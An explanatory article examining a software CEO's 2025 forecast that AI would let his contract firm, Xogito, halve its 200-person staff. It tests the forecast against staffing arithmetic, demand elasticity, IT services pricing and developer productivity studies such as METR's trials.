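# The Long Island software CEO who said AI would let him halve his staff

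## What the CEO said, and when

Gus Spathis is the founder and chief executive of Xogito, a software development firm in Plainview, New York, on Long Island. In the spring of 2025 he told Victor Ocasio, a reporter at the newspaper Newsday, that artificial intelligence would allow him to cut an operation of 200 employees by 50% and still produce more work than before. The paper published his remarks on 2 April 2025 and updated the article on 4 April. Spathis was talking about generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a written request.

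Many executives have said that AI makes programmers faster, and many have said that it will eliminate jobs. Spathis's claim is more useful than most because he gave a headcount and a percentage, so readers can check whether faster programming really lets a firm like his do more with half the people.

Details in the Newsday article clearly place the remark in early 2025. Spathis was using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and Newsday described GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, as OpenAI's most recent version. The remark is sometimes dated November 2026, but no interview from that month has been found. As of December 2026, the forecast is about twenty months old, and several newer generations of AI models have surpassed the tools it was based on.

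It was also early by the standards of the industry. Newsday set it beside a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in July 2024 and released in March 2025. Among technology companies in that survey, 88% used generative AI for at least one function, but only 36% used it for software engineering (55% used it for marketing). In a World Economic Forum survey from January 2025, 41% of employers planned to cut jobs by 2030 as AI automates tasks, and 77% were looking at training the staff they had. Those percentages count employers who plan some cut, however small, so they lend no particular support to a figure as large as a half. (The article also carried a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write nearly all code, which is a claim about code and not about staff.)

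### The firm

Xogito is a contract software firm, which means it earns its money by building software for clients rather than from a product of its own. *Gus Spathis*, an online business profile on The Org, lists him as Xogito's founder since 2008. The firm describes itself in *Xogito*, a page in the partner directory of Merge, whose platform connects software products to one another. It says there that it has worked fully remotely since 2009, and that it builds custom systems and modernises old ones for clients ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. It offers scoped projects, in which client and firm agree beforehand on what to build, and ongoing engagements, in which Xogito's people work alongside the client's own for as long as the client wants them.

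The type of business matters to the forecast. A company with its own product can put idle programmers to work on the next version. A contract firm needs a client to pay for the extra work, and if no client does, the firm is paying programmers who have nothing to do.

Remote working also makes it unclear where the 200 are based. LeadIQ, a sales-data vendor, places Xogito's employees on four continents, and the Plainview office where Spathis met the reporter was small. Halving the staff would cut about a hundred people, but nothing on record suggests that all of them would be Long Islanders. Newsday also did not specify whether the 200 included long-term contractors, whose contracts a firm can let lapse without a formal layoff.

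Spathis has some standing to judge the tools. Besides running Xogito, he was a technical co-founder of BackboneAI, which automates the exchange of data between companies, according to The Org. He also has a commercial interest in saying that AI has made his programmers far more productive, because Xogito now advertises "AI-accelerated development", though clients who read the claim may well ask for lower prices. That doesn't mean he was insincere, but it is a reason to want other evidence for the size of the effect.

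### A Tetris game within a minute

During the interview, Spathis typed "Create a Tetris game in Python" into Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Within 60 seconds, the model had produced a full page of code and an explanation of the steps in English. Spathis pressed another key, and a version of Tetris ran on his screen.

He was using the model as a coding assistant, an AI tool that writes or changes code when a programmer asks for it. The model gave one answer to one request, and a person ran the result and looked at it, so the Tetris demonstration was evidence only about assistants. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps with little supervision. Given a fault report, for instance, an agent searches the existing files, changes some of them, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. The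 distinction matters for headcount because an assistant shortens parts of a programmer's day, whereas an agent can take over a whole task, so one programmer may have several tasks under way at once.

It was still real evidence, since somebody who knew no Python could have got a working program that way. One kind of client work is very similar. Paul Trapani, co-founder of PassTech Development, another Plainview software firm, told Newsday that when a customer asks whether something is possible, his team might have AI write a proof-of-concept program, a rough version that only has to show that the idea works. He said a capable developer could probably write one in a few hours, while the AI generates it in minutes.

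Most client work is less familiar than Tetris, which is about as familiar a request as anyone could make. *This retro classic is the most re-released game of all time* (Stegner, 2026) describes releases from the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, to today's app stores. The word "Tetris" specifies the shapes of the pieces, the rules and what counts as finished, and a model has had many descriptions and imitations of the game to learn from. A client who wants to pass payroll data between two systems bought ten years apart can't specify the job in one word. Somebody has to find out what the client needs, which may well differ between departments, and then fit the new code to existing software. The Tetris program didn't have to fit older code or protect customer data, and nobody's wages depended on it. The services Xogito offers through Merge are closer to the payroll job, and include moving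 a client's older integrations to a new platform and converting data from several systems into a common form.

AI-generated code also has to be checked. In SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), a podcast episode from the IEEE Computer Society, Gorman and the host start from the view that established engineering habits become more important with AI assistance. These include writing tests before the code, splitting a program into small separate parts, merging and testing everyone's changes continually, and reviewing code all the time. Such habits help with known weaknesses of language models, including the need to limit how much text a model has to consider at once. All of this takes staff time that a one-minute demonstration doesn't show. Steven Skiena, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, told Newsday that people still had to oversee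 and fix the results, even though the tools were getting better at jobs that take programmers weeks or months.

In *Updating a side project with AI in 275 commits*, Hoyt gives an unusually exact account of how long one small job took with AI, the rebuilding of a wedding website. Hoyt would think of a feature, ask the AI to code it, review the code, fix the bugs and save the change as a "commit", and did this 275 times in about ten days. Smaller features took 10 to 15 minutes and larger ones an hour or two. Even at ten minutes each, 275 rounds would add up to about 46 hours. Hoyt, who is sceptical about AI in general, was pleased with the pace, and ten days does sound quick for a finished site. But this side project had no outside client to consult, and it still took a skilled person's attention from start to finish.

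Arcade games are still popular as demonstrations. In its headline, TechRadar's *I used Claude AI to build a Breakout clone in five minutes* compares that time with the hours that a version of Asteroids took with Claude a year earlier. The games are different, so the comparison is loose. Both times are longer than Spathis's minute, probably because they include the rounds of correction needed to turn a working program into a game that someone would want to play.

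### "50%" and "more than half"

The article's body and photo caption put the cut at 50%, but in the summary of findings near the top and the web page's description, tech employers on Long Island expect to reduce headcount by "more than half". No employer in the article gives a figure above 50%. The plural is also odd, because Xogito was the only one of the three local firms that foresaw a cut. SVAM International wanted enough new business to keep its staffing level, and Trapani spoke of not needing to hire. "More than half" looks like a loose summary of what Spathis said, so the number to use is 50%.

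According to the caption, Spathis could halve the operation "while also increasing productivity," but according to the article, he could do so "while getting more work done." The difference matters because productivity is output per hour of work, which can rise even if a smaller staff produces less in total. Getting more work done means total output rises, which half the staff can achieve only if output per person more than doubles. Newsday printed this stronger claim in quotation marks as Spathis's own words, while the 50% figure is the reporter's paraphrase.

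The article also uses 50% for the productivity gain at local firms, as a maximum in the summary ("as much as 50%") and a minimum in the text ("50% or higher"). A 50% gain means one and a half times the output in the same time. That differs from a 50% cut in staff and, on its own, falls well short of justifying one.

Near the end of the article, Spathis said that with his existing employees, "I need to find more business or need to shrink the staff down". This is compatible with his earlier statement if "allow" has its ordinary meaning. AI gives the firm more capacity than its current orders require, so it has to sell the extra capacity or cut it. On this reading, Spathis was forecasting that the staff would shrink if new business did not come. If Xogito had doubled its orders and kept all 200 people, he would still have been right about AI. It would count against him if Xogito had the new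 tools and the same orders but still needed 200 people.

He seems to have thought the cut was more likely than the growth, though that doesn't mean he had decided to make it. Newsday paraphrased him as seeing a crowded market in which his business would have to get leaner, and he then talked about "societal disruption" and people who cannot reskill.

Spathis named no date and no posts, and he did not say that he had decided anything. By contrast, *133 workers to lose jobs at Long Island health IT company* (Ocasio, 2026) reported on 5 November 2026 that Altera Digital Health would lay off 133 employees from its Melville office, beginning on 31 December and finishing in March. The dates came from filings with the state, which requires advance notice of large layoffs.

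### What is known of Xogito since

It is not publicly known whether Xogito later shrank. News and web searches up to December 2026 found no later interview in which Spathis returned to the subject, no exact headcount from the firm and no report of layoffs there. The searches did not cover New York State's register of layoff notices, so they cannot rule out a filing. Even if Xogito filed no notice, it could have shrunk by not replacing people who left or by ending contracts with people abroad.

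The remaining evidence comes from business directories. Merge's page listed Xogito as having 51 to 200 employees in February 2026, and ZoomInfo's *Xogito Group*, a listing by another vendor of sales data, gave the same range in June 2026. A firm could shrink from 200 employees to 100 and stay in that range. At most, the listings are evidence against large growth, and only if someone kept them up to date.

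LeadIQ gives a more exact number, approximately 94 employees as of February 2026. That is just under half of 200, but it is weak confirmation of the halving because LeadIQ does not explain how it counts and its other figures for the firm seem unreliable. It estimates Xogito's revenue at $100 million to $250 million, at least 16 times ZoomInfo's figure of $6.1 million. Combined with LeadIQ's headcount, that estimate implies more than $1 million in sales per employee. SVAM brings in roughly $60,000 to $95,000 per worker, based on Newsday's figures of 800 workers and $50 million to $75 million in annual sales.

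The headcount may be roughly right even if the revenue estimate is bad, since headcounts are probably easier to estimate. A bigger problem is that the 200 and the 94 come from different sources, which may well have counted different people. LeadIQ could easily miss contractors whom Spathis would include in his "operation". Without a LeadIQ figure from early 2025 for comparison, the 94 could mean either that the firm halved its staff or that LeadIQ would have counted about 94 people all along.

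## How a productivity gain becomes a smaller staff

Faster programming doesn't shrink a staff by itself. If Xogito's programmers become twice as fast, the firm can sell twice as much software, let half of them go, or do something in between. Getting from Spathis's AI tools to half the headcount takes four claims, each with an obvious objection:

1. AI raises output per hour of work. Perhaps, but a programmer who gets code faster also has more code to check and repair, so the amount of finished work may rise much less than the amount of code.
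2. The gain covers most of what the firm does. But a contract software firm also has to find out what clients want, get them to agree on it, test the result with them and run the project, and a tool that writes code may barely speed these things up.
3. The amount of work the firm sells doesn't grow as fast as its output per hour. The usual reply is that clients buy more software when it gets cheaper, possibly so much more that the firm needs everyone it has.
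4. The firm then needs fewer people. As arithmetic this is hard to dispute, but a firm may keep people it doesn't strictly need. Programmers aren't interchangeable, and the only one who understands a client's old billing system is hard to let go, even with half the week now empty.

### The arithmetic for 200 people

If the firm sells exactly as much work as before and output per hour rises by a fraction g, it needs 200 / (1 + g) people. A 50% gain leaves about 133 of the 200, a 75% gain leaves about 114, and only a 100% gain leaves 100. Later gains cut fewer jobs, since the first 50 percentage points cut about 67 and the next 50 cut about 33.

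Spathis expected half the staff to get more work done, which would require each person's output to more than double. For half the people to do 10% more work, each would have to produce 2.2 times as much as before, a gain of 120%. Nobody in the Newsday article gave a figure that high. Raman Puri, a vice president of SVAM International in Great Neck, estimated that AI had made many developers 50% to 75% more productive at coding. Gains of that size would let a firm cut 33% to 43% of its staff, which is less than half, and only if the amount of work stayed the same.

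The result is different if "50%" means half the time. A programmer who says that AI makes the job "50% faster" may mean that a ten-hour job now takes five. Output per hour has then doubled, and 100 people can do the work of 200. If Puri's 75% also means time saved, output per hour would quadruple and 50 people could do the work. By contrast, a 50% productivity gain saves a third of the time, and a 75% gain saves 43%. Spathis may well have been thinking of time saved, in which case a cut of one half follows directly, but Newsday reported the figures as gains in productivity.

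The term "productivity gain" is still ambiguous. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026), a Reuters report on the country's large outsourcing companies, quoted Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, on rivals who were pricing in productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years, which he thought reckless. At the end of that period, a firm of 200 would still need 111 to 118 people if the rivals meant output per hour, but only 40 to 60 if they meant time saved.

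### How much of the work AI speeds up

Puri's estimate was about coding, which is only part of a project. Let p be the share of working time that AI speeds up and s be how many times faster that part goes. Time per project then falls to (1 − p) + p/s of what it was.

If a project used to take 100 hours, 40 of them coding, and coding becomes 1.75 times as fast, the coding takes about 23 hours. The other 60 hours don't change, so the project takes 83 hours and the firm still needs about 166 of its 200 people. A 75% gain in coding speed raises the firm's productivity by only 21%. Even if coding took no time, the firm would need 120 people for the rest of the work. This calculation is known as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

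The table shows how many of the 200 people the firm would need for an unchanged amount of work.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 1.5 times as fast | 1.75 times as fast | 3 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 173 | 166 | 147 | 120 |
| 60% | 160 | 149 | 120 | 80 |
| 80% | 147 | 131 | 93 | 40 |
| 100% | 133 | 114 | 67 | 0 |

A speed-up, however large, can halve the staff only if it applies to at least half of the work. If the tools apply to 60% of the work, they would have to make that part six times as fast. If they apply to 80%, they would have to make it about 2.7 times as fast.

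This is also why a dramatic demonstration can have a small effect on staffing. Suppose AI writes one of Trapani's proof-of-concept programs in ten minutes instead of the three hours a developer needed, making the work 18 times as fast. If such programs took up 5% of Xogito's working time, the firm would still need 191 people.

The 40% is an illustration, and Xogito's real share isn't public. The share has probably grown since Spathis spoke, because coding agents can take over some of the testing and fixing too. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that clients were asking for savings mostly in software development, testing and the maintenance of existing applications, which together cover much more than writing new code. V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of the Indian outsourcing company Infosys, told Reuters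 that with coding agents "we no longer need basic coding". That would remove one kind of work entirely, but it doesn't show how long the remaining kinds take.

Smaller teams also lose less time to coordination, which the formula leaves out. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a team of five has only ten. Rob Collie, who runs P3 Adaptive, a 50-person data consultancy, thinks easier coordination may matter more to big software companies than the saved salaries. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (2026), he argued that a two- to threefold productivity gain lets a team of ten ship what a team of twenty used to.

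Suppose Xogito's people spend a fifth of their week keeping each other informed, and smaller teams cut this to a tenth. They would then have 90% of the week for other work instead of 80%, and the firm would need about 147 people rather than the 166 in the earlier example. But the effect is probably weaker at a contract firm, where 200 people are already split among many clients and a smaller team still has to have the same conversations with each client.

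### What happens when software gets cheaper

All of these figures are calculated for a fixed amount of work, which is unrealistic if AI makes software much cheaper, because customers would order more of it. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

If the time per project halves and the price falls in proportion, clients with a constant price elasticity of demand, e, will buy 2^e times as many projects. Each project takes half the labour it used to, so headcount goes from 200 to 200 × 0.5 × 2^e. At e = 0.5, the firm needs about 141 people. At e = 1, the extra orders offset the saved time and it still needs 200. At e = 1.5, it needs 283, so it would have to hire.

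The forecast of 100 people requires e = 0, meaning that clients would buy no more software at half the price. That is hard to believe, and it also rules out the extra work that Spathis expected. The firm could halve its staff and still do more work only if time per project fell by more than half. At e = 0.5, for instance, it would have to fall by three quarters. The firm would then do twice as many projects with 100 people, at a quarter of the old price. Above e = 1, no productivity gain would shrink the staff, because each gain would bring in more work than it saves.

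Optimists about programming jobs tend to overlook this threshold. Collie writes, "When something becomes cheaper, the world makes more of it", and calls it the only sentence in the essay that is certain. It is true whenever the elasticity is above zero, but jobs fall unless the elasticity reaches 1. At e = 0.5, the world gets 41% more software and the firm loses 59 people. Collie's evidence comes from working at Microsoft on what became Power BI, a tool that let ordinary office workers build reports that had once needed specialists. By Collie's account, the profession grew from thousands to millions and the original specialists became busier than ever. This is only one case, and Collie's firm sells the successor technology, but it shows that an elasticity well above 1 is possible.

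The elasticity matters less when the productivity gain is smaller, so optimists and pessimists differ most when AI is very good. If time per project falls only to 83% of what it was, as in the example of somewhat faster coding, and prices fall in proportion, the firm needs 182 people at e = 0.5 and 220 at e = 1.5.

Competition could make demand at a single firm behave differently from demand for software in general. If Xogito alone cut its prices, it could win clients from other firms, and its orders might rise steeply. If every firm has the same tools and makes the same cut, none wins clients from the others, and they share only the new demand that lower prices create. Spathis described his market as crowded, which suggests he expected his rivals to match any price cut.

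The other is that clients can use AI to write the software themselves. P3 Adaptive had gone without traditional software developers since its founding in 2013 because it couldn't justify a team of three. Collie thought that with AI, one developer could do the work of three. The company hired its first in January 2026 and a second in April. These hires are new demand for programmers, which supports the optimists about the profession, but none of that demand reaches a contract firm. Indian outsourcing executives told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that they were losing some work entirely as customers took it in-house. If time per project halves, e = 1 and clients take a fifth of the work in-house, Xogito needs 160 people even though the world is buying twice as much software.

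### Who keeps the saving

Lower prices don't follow automatically from faster work. They depend partly on the contract.

A hypothetical project takes 1,000 hours. The firm charges $100 an hour and pays its staff $70, so it earns $30,000. AI then halves the hours. If the contract is by the hour (known in the trade as "time and materials"), the client's bill drops from $100,000 to $50,000 and the firm's profit drops to $15,000. If the price is fixed, the client still pays $100,000 and the firm's profit rises to $65,000.

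Both contracts now need 500 hours of work, so they leave the same number of people idle, but the type of contract affects whether the firm can afford to keep them. Paying for the 500 idle hours costs another $35,000, which turns the profit on the hourly contract into a $20,000 loss. The fixed-price contract still makes $30,000, the same as before. So a firm that bills by the hour has to find new work or cut staff quickly, while a firm with fixed prices has some time and money to look for clients.

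The fixed-price advantage lasts until the next bid, when a competitor with the same tools could offer to do the project for $60,000 and still make $25,000. Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* quotes Jayesh Sanghrajka, the chief financial officer of Infosys, telling analysts on an earnings call that competition had intensified and that productivity in existing services "will get passed back to the client largely". New AI projects sold at better prices, probably because clients knew less about what they should cost.

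While prices fall by less than the time per project, orders grow more slowly and the staff shrinks more. If time per project halves but the price falls by only 25%, an elasticity of 1 brings in a third more projects and the firm needs 133 people. Halving the price would have kept all 200 busy. With only a 25% cut, margins would be very high, so a competitor would probably force the price down further.

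IT services firms still charge largely for time and materials, according to TBR's *How Will Advanced AI Impact Pricing, Labor Practices and Client Expectations?*, although some, such as Accenture, are moving to fixed prices, possibly as a step towards charging for results. Dhruvaraj gives the example of a client who sees three engineers deliver what used to take five and asks why the price hasn't changed. That ratio would leave Xogito with 120 people if it applied to all of its work. Some clients want a price cut of 25% to 30%. Others ask for more work at the same price, which keeps staff busy but brings in no more money.

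A few large contracts already divide the saving explicitly. Cognizant agreed in February 2026 to split AI-related cost savings with Daimler Truck, people familiar with the deal told Reuters. The German utility E.ON pays HCLTech nothing for the first year of a deal struck in June 2025, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), about 80% of contracts in the segment that handles finance, human resources and similar work for clients now use outcome measures. Results are easier to count in work like payroll processing, however, than in unfinished custom software.

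Xogito's scoped projects suit a fixed price, and its ongoing engagements suit an hourly or monthly rate. The firm's terms aren't public, but the more it earns from ongoing engagements, the sooner idle time would become a problem. "Find more business or need to shrink" is about what one would expect from the head of a firm that bills for time.

### Prices, sales and staffing in 2026

Spathis spoke before most of this had appeared in company accounts. By late 2026, the listed IT services companies, many of them Indian, had published enough to test parts of the argument. They are far larger than Xogito and do more than build software, but they face the same choice between selling the extra capacity and cutting it.

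Prices have clearly fallen. Sandeep Kalra, who heads the mid-sized Indian firm Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients were demanding the same work faster and for 25% to 30% less. Analysts at the brokerage Nomura put clients' AI-related savings at 25% to 40%, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), with the largest price cuts in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services. If a firm did the same work for 25% to 40% less and cut its staff in proportion, 200 people would become 120 to 150, so even the top of Nomura's range would not halve the staff. AI also doesn't account for the whole price reduction, since clients typically got 15% to 25% off at renewal before AI.

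Analysts at another brokerage, Kotak Institutional Equities, explained why such price cuts push firms towards smaller staffs. If AI lowers the cost of the work and the firm reduces its headcount in proportion, margins stay the same, according to NewsX's *Indian IT services growth to slow till FY2027*. The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range bound at 3 per cent* quotes Kotak as saying that the effect is "unambiguously negative for margins and revenues" if the firm lowers its prices at renewal and keeps as many people on the work. For example, a firm with revenue of $100 and staff costs of $70 would have $5 left after a 25% price cut if it kept everyone. With a quarter fewer people, it would have $22.50 left, the same 30% margin as before but on lower revenue.

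The effect on total revenue is much smaller so far. Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to take 3% to 4% off the Indian companies' revenue in the financial year to March 2027, Kotak's base case was 3.5%, and HCLTech put the figure for the industry at 3% to 5%. These figures are probably far below the 25% taken off a contract because contracts run for years, the cuts come mostly at renewal, and AI affects some kinds of work more than others. Gartner, a research firm, told Dhruvaraj that clients were reopening contracts early more often, but that the practice wasn't yet widespread. Xogito may have shorter contracts with its clients than TCS has with a bank, in which case lower prices would reach Xogito sooner.

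It is less clear whether cheaper work has brought in enough new work. K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, told Reuters that the company had so far offset the downward pressure with new business. Ashok Soota, chairman of the Indian firm Happiest Minds, went further, telling The Week (2026) that the firm passes its productivity savings on to customers and that "this only leads to an increase in volumes due to the large requirements". He was claiming that the elasticity is high, but he had good reason to reassure investors. But Sanghrajka said that growth at Infosys over the year had come mostly from better prices "because the volumes have been softer". "Volumes" may well have meant hours billed, which could fall even while clients received more software.

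Revenue at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by only 1% to 3% in April to June 2026. With price cuts of 3% to 4%, that implies perhaps 4% to 7% more work. The elasticity of demand would be 1 or higher if lower prices caused all of that increase, but some of it came from AI projects that clients would have wanted anyway, and weak client spending held growth down. The figures are consistent with an elasticity near 1, but they fit several other explanations about as well.

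Analysts also disagree about when demand will catch up:

- Nomura thinks the drag from lower prices could start to ease within two or three quarters, as much of the business has already been through one round of cuts. It expects AI-related work to grow from about 10% of the companies' business to between 15% and 20% by March 2028.
- Systematix Institutional Equities, in its review of the July to September quarter, thought that rapid advances in AI could still increase the pressure on prices in the near to medium term, as webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) reported.
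- CLSA, also a brokerage, saw AI-led volumes outweighing the lost revenue only by the financial year ending in March 2030, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

Collie, too, expects developer jobs to fall before they rebound. A delay of a few years may not matter much to an economist estimating long-run elasticity, but a contract firm has to pay its staff every month until orders arrive. Spathis could therefore be right that AI will let him halve his staff, even if the optimists are right about developer jobs over the decade.

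Globant (2026), a contract software firm outside India, reported revenue of $614 million for April to June, unchanged from a year earlier, while its headcount fell about 9%, from 30,084 to 27,411. Revenue per employee therefore rose by about 10%. Spathis forecast the same pattern on a much larger scale, with the smaller staff also doing more work in total. Globant's flat revenue suggests that its total work did not grow, though revenue is only a rough measure of work. Revenue then slipped to $611 million in the third quarter, 1% below a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Globant Posts $611.14 Million in Q3 Revenue as Sales Fall 1%* (2026).

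Globant's 9% reduction in staff didn't make its projects more profitable. Its direct costs rose by about 2% over the year to the second quarter, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 38.1% to 36.5%. More expensive staff, fees for AI tools and exchange rates could all have contributed. So a firm that halves its staff shouldn't expect to halve its costs. Globant now lets clients pay for output or consumption instead of hours, through a platform whose subscriptions were worth $52.8 million a year in the second quarter, about 2% of its sales.

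By contrast, EPAM, a Pennsylvania company in the same business, ended 2025 with about 56,600 people working on client projects, 2.7% more than a year before, according to EPAM's *Fourth Quarter 2025*. EPAM (2026) then reported third-quarter revenue of $1.426 billion, up 2.3%, which was slower growth than the 4.5% to 7.5% it had forecast for 2026 as a whole. Globant and EPAM can buy the same AI tools, so the difference between them is presumably due to their clients and management.

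### Xogito, SVAM and PassTech

The same productivity gain would affect the three Long Island firms in the Newsday article differently. Xogito had to find more business or shrink, SVAM hoped to win enough business to keep its 800 workers, and PassTech only had to avoid hiring.

PassTech has the easiest position. It employs about nine people, five of them local and four overseas. With a 50% gain across all their work, nine people can do what used to take thirteen or fourteen, so to keep everyone busy the firm needs only as much extra work as four or five people used to do. A couple of new clients might provide that. Its customers include manufacturers, law firms, labour unions and non-profits, some of which may have put off custom software because of the price. A firm this small also can't easily shrink, since each person probably does something nobody else does. The jobs lost are those it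 would otherwise have hired people to fill, which layoff counts don't include.

If SVAM became 50% to 75% more productive across everything it does, it would need 50% to 75% more work to keep 800 people busy. At unchanged prices, its annual sales would have to rise from Newsday's range of $50 million to $75 million to somewhere between $75 million and $131 million. If prices fell in line with labour time, SVAM would need just as much extra work, but its sales wouldn't grow. If Puri's gain applies only to coding, and coding is 40% of the work and becomes 1.75 times as fast, SVAM would need about 21% more work, which a growing firm might well find in two or three years.

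Puri planned to spend "millions" on AI tools and training because he believed AI would favour larger companies and squeeze small and medium-sized ones. Results in India have so far contradicted this. The four giants grew by 1% to 3%, while revenue rose by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms. Phil Fersht, who runs the research firm HFS, credited smaller firms with putting senior people on a job quickly and being flexible on price. Kotak's analysts added, in ANI's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026), that the established giants bear most of the lost revenue, which makes sense because they have the most old contracts to reprice. A challenger can offer the new, lower price without giving up existing revenue. But Persistent and Coforge are still much bigger than SVAM, and firms with 800 people, let alone 200, may not see the same growth.

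SVAM's low prices may also reduce the effect. DesignRush's *SVAM International Inc*, an undated directory profile, lists an average rate of $25 an hour and more than 800 consultants. An hour saved at $25 is worth much less to a client than an hour saved at $100, so the client has less reason to demand a discount or bring the work in-house. The rate probably doesn't apply to all of SVAM's work, since 800 people each billing 2,000 hours a year at $25 would bring in $40 million, less than the sales Newsday reported.

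Xogito is in between, arguably the most awkward position. With a 50% gain across all its work, it would have to sell what used to be the output of another 100 people to keep its 200 busy. A couple of new clients wouldn't bring in that much work, and Spathis didn't mention any plan like Puri's to invest in growth. But he could shrink the firm more gently than the word "trim" suggests, by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of the staff leave in an ordinary year, the 200 would fall to 170 after one year, 145 after two and 104 after four. That would nearly halve the staff without layoffs, although Xogito couldn't choose who left, and the programmers with the best offers elsewhere would probably go first.

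## How much AI speeds up software work

Xogito could halve its staff and still deliver more only if AI more than doubled each person's output across the whole job. When Spathis spoke, the best-known experiment showing a gain that large had used a task almost as simple as his Tetris game. Field experiments had found productivity gains of about 25%, and a trial of the model he was using soon found a loss in productivity.

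### The evidence in spring 2025

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time, which is equivalent to about 2.3 times the output per hour. But basic web servers are a standard exercise, so the model's training data probably included many of them. The programmers could also see the automatic tests that their server had to pass, whereas clients rarely define a job that well.

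Cui and co-authors tested Copilot on ordinary work in field experiments at Microsoft (which owns GitHub), Accenture and a third company. The experiments gave the tool to randomly chosen developers, so the result can't simply reflect keener programmers choosing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts the gain in those experiments at roughly 26%. At that rate, a firm of 200 would need about 159 people to do the same work. Even 26% may be too high, because the experiments counted pull requests (packages of changes submitted for review), and a programmer who splits the same job into smaller packages submits more of them.

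The trial closest to Spathis's demonstration appeared in July 2025, three months after the Newsday article. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Spathis showed to Newsday.

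Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The study included few developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer), but a doubling of speed was far outside that range.

The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, which equal 61% to 64% more output per hour. Puri's estimate of 50% to 75% for SVAM was therefore quite ordinary for early 2025. It could have been right for SVAM, but experts with similar expectations were badly wrong about METR's developers.

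Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

METR's setting was hard for AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues note that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Xogito's programmers probably work on both familiar and unfamiliar code. A programmer who takes over a new client's ten-year-old system lacks the knowledge that made METR's developers fast without AI, but one who has worked alongside the same client's staff for years is in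 much the same position as those developers.

### From assistants to agents

Spathis was predicting what AI would let him do, so the tools released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet matter more than the one he was using at the time.

Becker and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent on several of the projects in METR's trial, could often get the core of a task right by itself, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent to which a developer can assign a reported bug, as they would to a colleague. The agent works on a remote computer and sends back a pull request for review. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also work this way.

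One participant in METR's trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they could believe AI had slowed the work down in February 2025, but found it much harder to believe that newer models would.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include no effect. Doubling output per hour would require tasks to take 50% less time. The most favourable end of either interval is 38% less time, or about 1.6 times the output per hour.

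METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50). Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose AI cut the time by 90% on the tasks a developer held back, as in that example, and by 18% on everything else. The held-back tasks would then need to make up about 44% of the developer's pre-AI working time for the developer's overall speed to double. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so a doubling was probably still unusual among these developers in late 2025. But METR's sample may well have missed the people whose speed did double.

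Agents also make task times a less useful measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. A trial that compares tasks one by one could also miss much of the benefit of running three agents at once.

### More code, a little more software

Trials are now harder to run, so much of the evidence on agents comes from tracking what developers produce. Demirer and colleagues studied the activity of more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, and compared each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than a trial because developers chose when to adopt the tools. As a check, the economists ran the same comparison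 on coding tools without AI.

The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The last column shows how many people it would take to do the work 200 people did before, if each measure accurately reflected output.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI | People needed for the work of 200 |
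|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 12 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 51 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 71 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 80 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 133 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 154 |

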